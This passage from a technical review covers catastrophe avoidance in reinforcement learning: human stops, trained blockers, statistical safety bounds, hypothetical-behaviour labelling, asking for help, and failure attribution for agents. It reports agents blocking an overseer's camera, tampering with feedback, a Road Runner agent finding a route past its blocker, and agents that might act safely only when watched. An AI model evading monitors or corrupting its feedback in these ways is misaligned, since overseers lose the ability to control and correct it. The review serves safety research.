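where $a$ is the agent's action and $a_h$ is the human's, each a list of numbers such as steering and acceleration. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover. Suppose the vehicle is braking, $(0,-1)$, and the human brakes while steering slightly away from the verge, $(0.3,-0.9)$. The cost is only 0.05, so the late takeover barely penalises the braking. But if the human steers without braking, the cost is 1, even if braking was also a good response.

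Another approach removes the agent's incentive to prepare for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), train the agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful later. That judgement must not depend on the action's actual results. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera increases reward only in later steps, so this training gives the agent no reason to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports a camera-blocking rate of 0 percent with ideal approval. The method requires a judgement on every action, from a person or a model of a person, and it loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It also doesn't prevent harmful actions that get approval straight away. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks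 they considered limited.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) deals with agents that could corrupt their own feedback. Before the agent acts, the supervisor judges a proposed action. The agent then carries out a second action, drawn independently from the same policy. If the second action tampers with the feedback, the corrupted signal doesn't reinforce that action. The drawback is that people have to judge actions whose results they may never see, and a late key press can't provide this kind of feedback.

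Developers can also keep the stop mechanism out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that shutdown and override mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues for external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Protecting the mechanism prevents the agent from disabling it, but the supervisor still has to notice the hazard before using it.

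## What cheap signals miss about rare catastrophes

A review of 200 episodes will almost certainly find a hazard that occurs in 6 percent of episodes, but it has only a 2 percent chance of finding one that occurs once in 10,000. For common mistakes, a developer can make up for the coarseness of stops and yes-or-no verdicts by collecting more feedback. This is harder for catastrophes because they rarely appear in the data, and a one-bit signal doesn't distinguish a disaster from a nuisance. After a successful stop, the developer also can't see what would have happened without it, and an episode may have passed only by luck.

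### A thousand verdicts about a rare event

Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian in one episode out of 10,000, and an evaluator gives a correct verdict on every episode. The chance that 1,000 episodes include no collision is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.905$$

so about nine times in ten the learner gets no example of the event it most needs to avoid.

A verdict that is "unsafe" with probability $p$ carries on average

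$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p=0.0001$ this is 0.00147, so a thousand verdicts carry roughly 1.5 bits in total. If half the episodes were unsafe, the same work would yield 1,000 bits. Most of the 1.5 bits comes from the small chance that a collision turns up. In the likely case that all 1,000 verdicts are "safe", they supply only 0.14 bits.

### What a clean record proves

Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anybody. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, a 2026 paper on estimating such risks, cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that zero observed events don't justify concluding that the risk is zero. They do justify an upper bound. If catastrophes occur at rate $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest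 rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a catastrophe bound the rate below 10 percent, 299 bound it below 1 percent, and 2,995 bound it below 0.1 percent. Bounding it below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 such trials, or about 500 hours of driving if each episode lasts one minute.

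An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would still pass this test 5 percent of the time. If the developer retrains after every failure and restarts the count, but the retraining doesn't help, the agent has a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies the same bound to an agent's approved actions, adds that a bound on failures per action is not a bound on failures over a whole period of operation. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3 percent chance of at least one failure. A vehicle with one catastrophe per 10,000 episodes has a 63 percent chance of at least one during its next 10,000.

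The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use. Suppose the 30,000 test episodes consist of 1,000 runs on each of 30 routes, and the route alone determines whether a catastrophe can happen. The test then amounts to 30 independent trials, and as many as 9.5 percent of all routes could be dangerous.

It also assumes that the supervisor misses nothing. If the supervisor overlooks a fraction $m$ of catastrophes, an episode gets an "unsafe" verdict with probability $p(1-m)$, and the clean record limits only that product:

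$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

| Share of catastrophes missed | Bound after 29,956 "safe" verdicts | "Safe" verdicts needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 20% | 1 in 8,000 | about 37,400 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | about 59,900 |
| 86.4% | 1 in 1,360 | about 220,000 |
| 100% | none | no number is enough |

The paid testers in Anthropic's study let through 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. A developer can estimate $m$ by planting recordings of known catastrophes among those a supervisor reviews. A supervisor who catches 29 out of 29 planted examples probably misses fewer than 10 percent of similar catastrophes. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of catastrophe, and a hazard that is always out of the camera's view belongs in the last row.

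Testing may also find some failures and miss others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of the failure types that haven't appeared yet. With high probability, the bound stays above the true value throughout testing, so a developer can check it after every test and stop once it falls below a chosen limit. The basic version requires test inputs to be drawn independently from one distribution.

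### Lost severity, hidden outcomes and luck

Suppose driving policy A scrapes a kerb in 1 percent of episodes and never does anything worse, while policy B never touches a kerb but hits a pedestrian in 0.1 percent. In 1,000 episodes of each, the evaluator rejects about ten of A's and one of B's, so a learner that minimises rejections prefers B. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as scraping a kerb, B does 1,000 times as much harm as A.

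The algorithm can discard information about how severe a catastrophe is, even when the supervisor provides it. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a learner that clips every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe was no larger than a single ordinary reward.

Stops create a different problem because they change the outcome the developer wants to measure. If a safety driver stops a vehicle 100 times and it never crashes, the driver may have prevented 100 crashes or none. The record of a stop shows that the driver predicted a crash, but not whether the prediction was right. For the same reason, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* distinguishes the failure rate under review from the rate without it, which an operator needs to know before removing the reviewer. *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with the safety control on and off. A developer can do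 this in a simulator or on a closed track, but not among real pedestrians.

Accepted episodes can also involve hidden risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that people can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. If overtaking on a blind bend leads to a crash once in 100 attempts, an evaluator who judges by results accepts the other 99. Under RLSF's majority rule for dividing verdicts, overtaking there has an estimated 99 percent chance of being safe and gets a cost of zero. More episodes would only make that estimate more precise. The evaluator would have to reject the manoeuvre as reckless even when no crash occurred, which is possible only if the danger is visible.

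### A trained blocker in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. Deep reinforcement learning needs far more steps than a person can watch, so they trained a classifier, the blocker, to take over from the human overseer. One of two co-authors vetoed actions in a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. The blocker learned from those vetoes, then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. To avoid missing catastrophes, the researchers started with a threshold that made the blocker block too many actions and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

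The catastrophe was different in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the blocker overseeing them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including attempts by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering it.

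Road Runner was much harder. An agent that dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Random exploration and a reward for getting past the blocker were enough to produce this behavior, without the agent needing to model the blocker.

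The researchers then looked through the blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Even the lowest rate still amounts to 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

### Why prevention leads to forgetting

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a human blocking catastrophic actions at first. Later, nobody blocked the agents, and they only received penalties for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to approach zero in any of the games.

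To find out why, the researchers counted how often a protected Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. The table gives attempts per episode.

| | Picks actions at random according to its policy | Always picks its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Has stopped learning | 0.003 | 0 |

While it was still learning, the agent attempted catastrophic actions even more often when it always picked its most probable action, so random choices can't explain the attempts. They became rare only when learning stopped. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

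While the training data include catastrophes, the penalties keep the probability of the bad action low. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, every update comes from ordinary play. Because the neural network uses the same weights for many situations, some of these updates happen to raise that probability again, and nothing corrects this until the agent tries the action. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes the same cycle for a car that forgets that running people over is bad and has to do it a few more times to relearn.

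A blocker makes the relearning harmless, because the agent gets the penalty without the catastrophe. But it has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. A developer who removes it after a long clean record recreates the conditions under which the unprotected agents failed.

Preventing catastrophes also leaves the blocker with fewer examples of them to learn from. Early in Pong training, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one in 100,000 was. Further human labelling then produced almost nothing but safe examples, even though the agent could still reach unfamiliar states later. Saunders says in the interview that the human must then either watch throughout or return whenever the system detects a new situation.

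### The cost of finding enough catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a blocker as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. Pong took only about four hours because $\rho$ was small and 120 examples were enough to teach such a simple rule. In the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from. Watching it for that long would take a person at least a year.

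The problem is worse for the vehicle. At one catastrophe per 10,000 one-minute episodes, a person would have to watch 1.2 million episodes, or 20,000 hours at normal speed, to collect 120 examples. That is about ten years of full-time work, and a blocker that protects pedestrians would probably need many more than 120 examples.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce this labour with a learned model that predicts the next state and reward. Early in training, their system planned its actions with this model under human supervision, and its successful episodes gave a conventional learner a head start. The blocker learned from the human's decisions during this planning phase. The table compares this blocker with one trained on a conventional agent's behaviour in Island Navigation,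 a small grid world where entering the water is a catastrophe. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe actions that the blocker caught.

| Steps labelled by a human | Accuracy, with planning | Accuracy, conventional | Precision, with planning | Precision, conventional | Recall, with planning | Recall, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
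| 500 | 78% | 57% | 69.4% | 53% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 80% | 52% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Planning roughly halved the labour needed to reach the same accuracy, with 500 steps doing as well as 1,000 conventional ones, but the gain came from fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues write that their blocker had higher recall on average, but their figures average 98 percent with planning and 98.5 percent without. The table gives no evidence that fewer labels were enough to catch the same share of catastrophes.

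The full system was much safer during training than a conventional learner with a blocker. With 1,000 labelled steps in each case, it caused 7 catastrophes instead of 54 in one grid world and 22 instead of 157 in Island Navigation. Much of this came from faster learning, since even without a blocker the system caused fewer catastrophes (49 and 100) than the conventional learner did with one. The 22 catastrophes in Island Navigation happened even though the blocker had perfect recall on a held-out test, so such a result doesn't guarantee that a blocker will catch every catastrophe in training. Both worlds were tiny, and the experiment held human labour fixed, so it didn't measure how much labour a given level of safety requires.

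*UniIntervene++* (2026) extends the trained blocker to real robots. It trains a separate intervention agent alongside the policy to decide when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control. A human can still step in if the agent makes a mistake, which is sensible given how the Road Runner blocker failed.

### Remedies and the gaps they close

No single remedy deals with all four problems.

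| Remedy | Too few catastrophes in the data | Lost severity | Outcome hidden by a stop | Lucky episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity grades | No | Yes | Only by the supervisor's forecast | No |
| Near-miss reports | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if the danger was visible |
| Stored rare examples | Only for known kinds | No | No | No |
| Judging hypothetical behaviour | Yes | With graded labels | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Partly |
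| Asking for help | Reduces the need for examples | No | No | Yes, with a safe mentor |

Severity grades are the easiest to add. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), on designing safer agents, matches responses to levels of potential regret: logging for low, slower operation or a notification for medium, and interrupting the agent or switching to a fail-safe mode for high. These levels govern a running system, but human graders could use similar anchors. They could probably answer "Would this have needed an emergency stop?" more consistently than they could rate harm from one to ten. If the agent was stopped, the grade is still a forecast of the harm that would have followed, and most sets of 1,000 episodes will contain no top grades.

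A developer should also avoid adding all the grades into one total, because an agent could then make up for a collision by scraping fewer kerbs. *R-BED* holds that a prohibited or irreversible harm is never acceptable just because the expected harm is small, which suggests setting a separate limit for catastrophes.

Near-miss reports provide more examples than collision reports. Suppose a vehicle comes within half a metre of a pedestrian in 1 percent of episodes, and one in 100 of these near misses ends in a collision. A thousand episodes then contain about ten near misses, and verdicts on whether each episode had a near miss carry about 81 bits in total, compared with 1.5 bits for verdicts on collisions. The added information helps training if collisions usually begin as such near misses.

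Counting near misses helps less with proving safety. If at most 1 percent of near misses become collisions, then 299 episodes without a near miss would be enough to bound the collision rate at 1 in 10,000. But establishing the 1 percent takes 299 near misses without a collision, and collecting those takes about 29,900 episodes if there is one near miss per 100 episodes. This method therefore saves episodes only if the developer can stage near misses safely or knows the 1 percent from another source.

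Storing rare examples helps keep a learner from forgetting them. The Space Invaders learner kept its last million observations and drew 32 at a time for training. If one stored observation in 100,000 is catastrophic, only about one batch in 3,100 contains a catastrophe. A separate store that never deletes catastrophes could supply one for every batch. Saunders and colleagues did something similar for two of their blockers by giving the safe and the catastrophic examples equal total weight. This approach depends on the stored examples still resembling current hazards. In Road Runner, it wouldn't have helped with deaths at the top of the screen until somebody had labelled one.

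### Judging catastrophes that never happened

If an agent can imagine a collision, a person can label it without anybody getting hurt. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version of this ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then creates hypothetical episodes $\tau$ by maximising

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

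where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the episode under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the episode has to be. There are four versions of $J$. They look for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything labelled before. High predicted rewards can expose dangerous behaviour that the model mistakes for good, while low ones supply examples of disasters. The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the agent plans with the resulting reward model.

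In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained in a corner far from a trap and later had to start next to it. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on states the agent had visited learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The users were simulated and always right. The amount of realism needed also varied by task, since navigation worked only without the realism term, whereas a car-racing game worked best when every episode had to follow the world model. Reddy and colleagues trained the world models on random behaviour, which could be dangerous in reality, though they suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

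In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena. In one version, it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Judging imagined episodes took another 10 person-hours. The contractors drew a curve over each short clip to show how good or bad every moment was, with negative values close to the edge.

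Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Even in the best case, the conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to fall. But it collected all three apples, while ReQueST's agent averaged two. Removing the contractors' falls from the data made no significant difference to the final agent's safety, so the world model didn't need recordings of falls.

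When feedback was limited to three labels, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined episodes showed it eating one. Feedback given as curves avoided this shortage of examples by also grading how close the agent came to an apple. The rare event here was a success rather than a disaster, but the shortage was the same.

Rahtz and colleagues note that this approach depends on having states that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, for example, goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. People must also recognise the danger when they see it, and they may miss subtle tampering by a more capable system. ReQueST deliberately selects unusual episodes, so its labels can't be used to estimate how often a catastrophe will happen in use. The developer still needs the 29,956 clean episodes, or other evidence, to bound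 that rate.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent can also avoid some catastrophes without any examples of them by handing control to a mentor (a trusted person or policy) when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues give each step $t$ a probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's chance of surviving $T$ steps is the product $\prod_t\mu_t$, so small risks accumulate.

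They assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. If the mentor's action in state $s'$ is $\pi^m(s')$, using it in a similar state $s$ must be almost as safe as asking again:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the risk can change.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. If there are 10,000 regions and the agent has asked about hardly any of them, it might guess wrong in half. Under the proof's risk function, each wrong guess then causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times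 on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding one over a million steps is about four in a million.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then learns to predict the mentor's action. It acts on the prediction if the mentor has chosen that action in a nearby state, and otherwise asks the mentor. As $T$ grows, the agent's extra risk over the mentor's and the fraction of steps on which it asks both approach zero. Because the agent copies the mentor's actions, it never has to learn from an episode that went well by luck.

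In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent, but these agents have to ask a great many questions. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps asks on 10 percent of them when $n=2$, 53 percent when $n=10$ and 93 percent when $n=100$. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and they leave learning from bad but survivable experiences, such as near misses, to future work.

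Other methods request human help at different times. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains robots to recognise and avoid states they can't leave on their own, and to call a person if they enter one anyway. This reduces the need for supervision when a robot has pushed an object off a table, but a call made after a press has crushed a child's hand comes too late to prevent the injury. For language-model agents, *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for abstaining before an uncertain action, since an agent often can't take back a sent message or restore a deleted record.

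The newest theoretical proposal needs no measure of similarity. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent rewards between 0 and 1 but have it believe that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is now a large number. An agent used to high rewards has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most

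$$1-(L+1)q$$

and it hands control to a mentor once its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough $L$, the agent's own policy never causes an event that a short program can describe unless a mentor has caused it first. The mentor only needs to know a safe action and, unlike the human in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe. The expected number of times the agent hands control to the mentor for safety is finite, however long it runs. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentor.

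The agent considers every computable environment, so no computer can run it exactly. It also treats beneficial new events the same way it treats dangerous ones, so it may never achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities if those results would count as a new event. It could also build a successor that lacks its caution, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

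## Checking that blame fell on the right step

An agent can pass its safety tests even though its learned costs blame the wrong steps. For example, a vehicle that has learned not to brake near the verge drives well until a gust of wind pushes it there. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that blame fell on the right steps, and a developer has to check which steps the costs blame. Most of the tests below need a simulator, or at least an environment that the developer can restore to an earlier state, but varying the assumed delay needs only recorded feedback.

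### Adding a known delay

In a simulator, the developer knows the true reward for every step and decides when feedback arrives. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) follows the usual procedure of withholding each reward for a fixed number of steps and comparing the returns of fully trained agents. Delayed rewards hurt both algorithms it tested less than delayed observations or actions did. But returns don't show which steps got the blame, and neither do the landings that Pronovost and colleagues counted in their delay experiment.

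The average position of the blame is a more direct measure. If $\hat c_t\ge 0$ is the learned cost of step $t$, it is

$$\bar t=\frac{\sum_t t\,\hat c_t}{\sum_t \hat c_t}$$

The developer trains a cost model on a fixed set of recordings, moves every piece of feedback $n$ steps later, and trains again from scratch. Suppose the blame for the vehicle's swerve centres on step 100 at first and on step 110 when $n=10$. The blame moved as far as the feedback did, so the learner isn't compensating for the added delay at all. If the learner has a delay setting, raising it by 10 should move the blame back to step 100. If it doesn't, the most likely fault is a wrong conversion from seconds to steps.

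The recordings have to stay the same because a later stop in live training also lengthens the episode and changes what the agent learns to do. Plotting the blame assigned to each step also helps, since blame split evenly between steps 90 and 110 has the same average position as blame on step 100.

To imitate a supervisor who waits to see what happens, the developer can use the simulated expert of Zhu and colleagues, who takes over once recent errors add up to more than a tolerance, and raise that tolerance. With an error of 0.1 per step, raising it from 1 to 2 delays the takeover by ten steps, but a sudden error of 5 still triggers a takeover at once. Unlike a fixed lag, this delay depends on the errors, so a learner tuned to a constant lag could pass the fixed-delay test and fail this one. Neither test shows whether the real supervisor's delays resemble the simulated ones.

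### Moving the assumed delay

The true costs are unknown in real recordings, so the developer has to compare learners trained under several assumed delays. Success rates are a poor basis for the comparison because they can vary too much between runs. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, for example, confirming the gap between the best and worst credit windows would take roughly 650 independent runs per window.

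It takes less work to put each trained policy in the same few states and compare their actions. For the vehicle, a good test state is one where a gust of wind has pushed it beside the verge without the agent swerving. If a policy trained with an assumed delay of 0.8 seconds brakes there 90 percent of the time, and one trained with 0.4 seconds brakes 20 percent of the time, then what the policies learned about braking depends mostly on the assumed delay.

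Placing a penalty too early may do more harm than placing it too late. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots from human takeovers, treats the start of a takeover as a period of adaptation before the recovery begins, and normally places the penalty after this period. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, reduced success at erasing a whiteboard from 65 to 50 percent, because the learner then counted the adaptation movements as part of the recovery. *ROVE* argues that placing the penalty slightly late is safer, since this only leaves out a few good actions. That is plausible but untested, because the comparison didn't include a late penalty.

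The blame may still be wrong even if the policy stays the same under every setting. All the assumed delays may be too short to reach back to the mistake, or the swerve and the braking may always occur together.

### Two ratios for the location of blame

Low and colleagues checked TraCeS, which learns a cost for each step from verdicts on whole runs, against the simulator's true costs. They used two ratios:

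$$R_{\text{harmless}}=\frac{\text{mean learned cost of steps with true cost 0}}{\text{mean learned cost of the episode}}$$

$$R_{\text{near}}=\frac{\text{mean learned cost in a 5-step window around the violation}}{\text{mean learned cost of the episode}}$$

The violation is the first step at which the accumulated true cost crosses the limit. The harmless-step ratio and the near-violation ratio both equal 1 when blame is spread evenly. Low and colleagues found a harmless-step ratio below 1 and a near-violation ratio above 1, as expected when blame is concentrated on the violation.

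In an example 20-step episode, the vehicle swerves at step 6, brakes at steps 10 and 11, and has a wheel off the road from step 12 to step 15. The simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step with a wheel off the road. The total exceeds the limit of 2 at step 14, so the violation is at that step and the window covers steps 12 to 16. In each row of the table, the learned costs add up to 2, so their mean over the 20 steps is 0.1.

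| What the learner blames | Learned costs | Harmless steps | Near the violation | Near the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step equally | 0.1 at each step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The violation | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 at steps 12 to 15; 0.025 elsewhere | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| The braking | 0.82 at steps 10 and 11; 0.02 elsewhere | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The swerve | 1.62 at step 6; 0.02 elsewhere | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

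For the learner that blames the violation, the 16 harmless steps average 0.025, which is $0.025/0.1=0.25$ times 0.1. The steps in the window total 1.625 and average 0.325, which is $0.325/0.1=3.25$ times 0.1.

The learner that found the swerve gets the same two ratios as the one that blames the braking, and both look worse than a learner that spreads blame evenly. This happens because the simulator measures the position of the wheels, which were still on the road at step 6. The ratios can reveal blame that is spread out or placed on irrelevant stretches, but not a missed cause.

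Placing blame at the violation is less of a problem in TraCeS than in Expert Intervention Learning. The TraCeS agent also accounts for future costs, so it can still learn to avoid the swerve, while the Expert Intervention Learning agent accounts only for the immediate cost.

To test for earlier causes, the developer can add a swerve to a safe simulated episode and keep the episode if the vehicle then leaves the road. The last column of the table uses a window around the swerve, from step 4 to step 8, and only the learner that found the swerve scores above 1 there. The maximum ratio for a window of this size is 4 in a 20-step episode and 200 in a 1,000-step one, so these ratios are comparable only between episodes of similar length.

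### Replaying an episode with one action replaced

If the simulator can return to an earlier state, the developer can replace a suspected action and see whether the harm disappears. Suppose the original vehicle swerved at step 100 and started braking at step 103. The developer runs the simulation 100 times with each combination of actions, while other traffic varies at random. The counts are invented.

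| At step 100 | From step 103 | Runs that leave the road |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Brake | 30 |
| Swerve | Coast | 80 |
| Straight on | Brake | 0 |
| Straight on | Coast | 0 |

Replacing the swerve removes the harm, while replacing the braking makes it worse. If $a$ is the original action and $a'$ its replacement, the effect from the same restored state is

$$\Delta=P(\text{harm}\mid a)-P(\text{harm}\mid a')$$

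This is +30 percentage points for the swerve and −50 for the braking. A learner that assigned braking a large penalty would have the sign wrong.

Zhang stresses that $\Delta$ is defined relative to the chosen replacement. If steering back to the lane at step 103 led to only 5 bad runs, braking would have an effect of +25 points compared with steering, even though braking is still far better than coasting. The number of runs matters too. With ten runs per action, three failures after swerving and none after driving straight would be weak evidence, because all three would fall in the swerving group about one time in ten by chance.

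The replay also has to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored snapshots of a test environment in which software tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference came from the environment. Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position. Restoring that too made every copy match the original.

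A developer should therefore replay the episode unedited and compare it with the original run before replacing anything. It isn't enough to compare copies with each other or to compare final results, which were the same in every case here. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how much such mismatches affect an agent that reacts to them.

Even if replacing an action removes the harm, that action may not be the only cause. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) took 30 failed runs of programming agents, corrected the step that annotators had blamed, and let the agents continue. All 30 then succeeded. The paper presents this as evidence that the blamed step lay on a path to the failure, but not that it was the only cause. A correction can also rescue a run from someone else's mistake. Expert steering at step 108 might save the vehicle even if its braking was not a fault. Conversely, if the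 vehicle swerves twice and either swerve is enough to cause harm, replacing only one won't prevent the harm.

### Disconnecting the stop button

A falling stop rate doesn't show that hazards have become rarer, so the developer has to count the hazards separately. Even RIFT's formal guarantee, proved by Pronovost and colleagues, is only that its policy has a stop rate no higher than the prior policy's.

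In a simulator, the developer can freeze the policy, let the supervisor watch as usual, and record each press of the stop button without halting the agent, while the simulator counts the hazards. In the earlier example of a halved stop rate, 1,000 episodes with the button disconnected would contain about 50 hazards if the agent had become safer, but still about 100 if the hazards had moved to where the supervisor couldn't see them. Running about 440 episodes before training and 440 after would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

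If the same policy crashes in 1 percent of episodes with the button connected and 10 percent without, the supervisor is preventing most of the crashes. The agent must not be able to tell which condition it is in, or it may behave well only when the button works. This test counts hazards but doesn't identify the step that caused them, and it misses any hazard that the simulator can't represent.

### Finding the faulty step in a language-model agent's run

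Developers of language-model agents often ask a person or another model to read a failed run and name the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each with one step labelled as decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models initially did little better than chance at finding that step.

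They have improved a good deal since. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on short and long runs from Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map how later steps used earlier ones, then traces the failure back along those links. The paper also used 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs.

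| Failed runs | Best result | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, about 9 steps long | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | not reported |
| Who&When, about 29 steps long | Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | not reported |
| Who&When, all 184 | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The scores on the long runs move in steps of 3.6 points, which implies only 28 runs, so the ranking of models on those runs could easily change.

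Who&When Pro has more reliable labels because its builders planted the errors. They replayed a successful run up to some step and injected a mistake. *ReCast* (2026) describes how they kept only the runs that then failed. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own. When GLM-5.2 simply read the whole run, it found the exact step in 17.9 percent of Who&When runs and 69.7 percent of Who&When Pro runs.

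Part of the difficulty may come from how a model produces its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier located the faulty step in 47.6 percent of short runs, compared with 14.3 percent for the best prompt. The classifier learned from labelled runs, so it may have picked up the annotators' habits as well as signs of the error.

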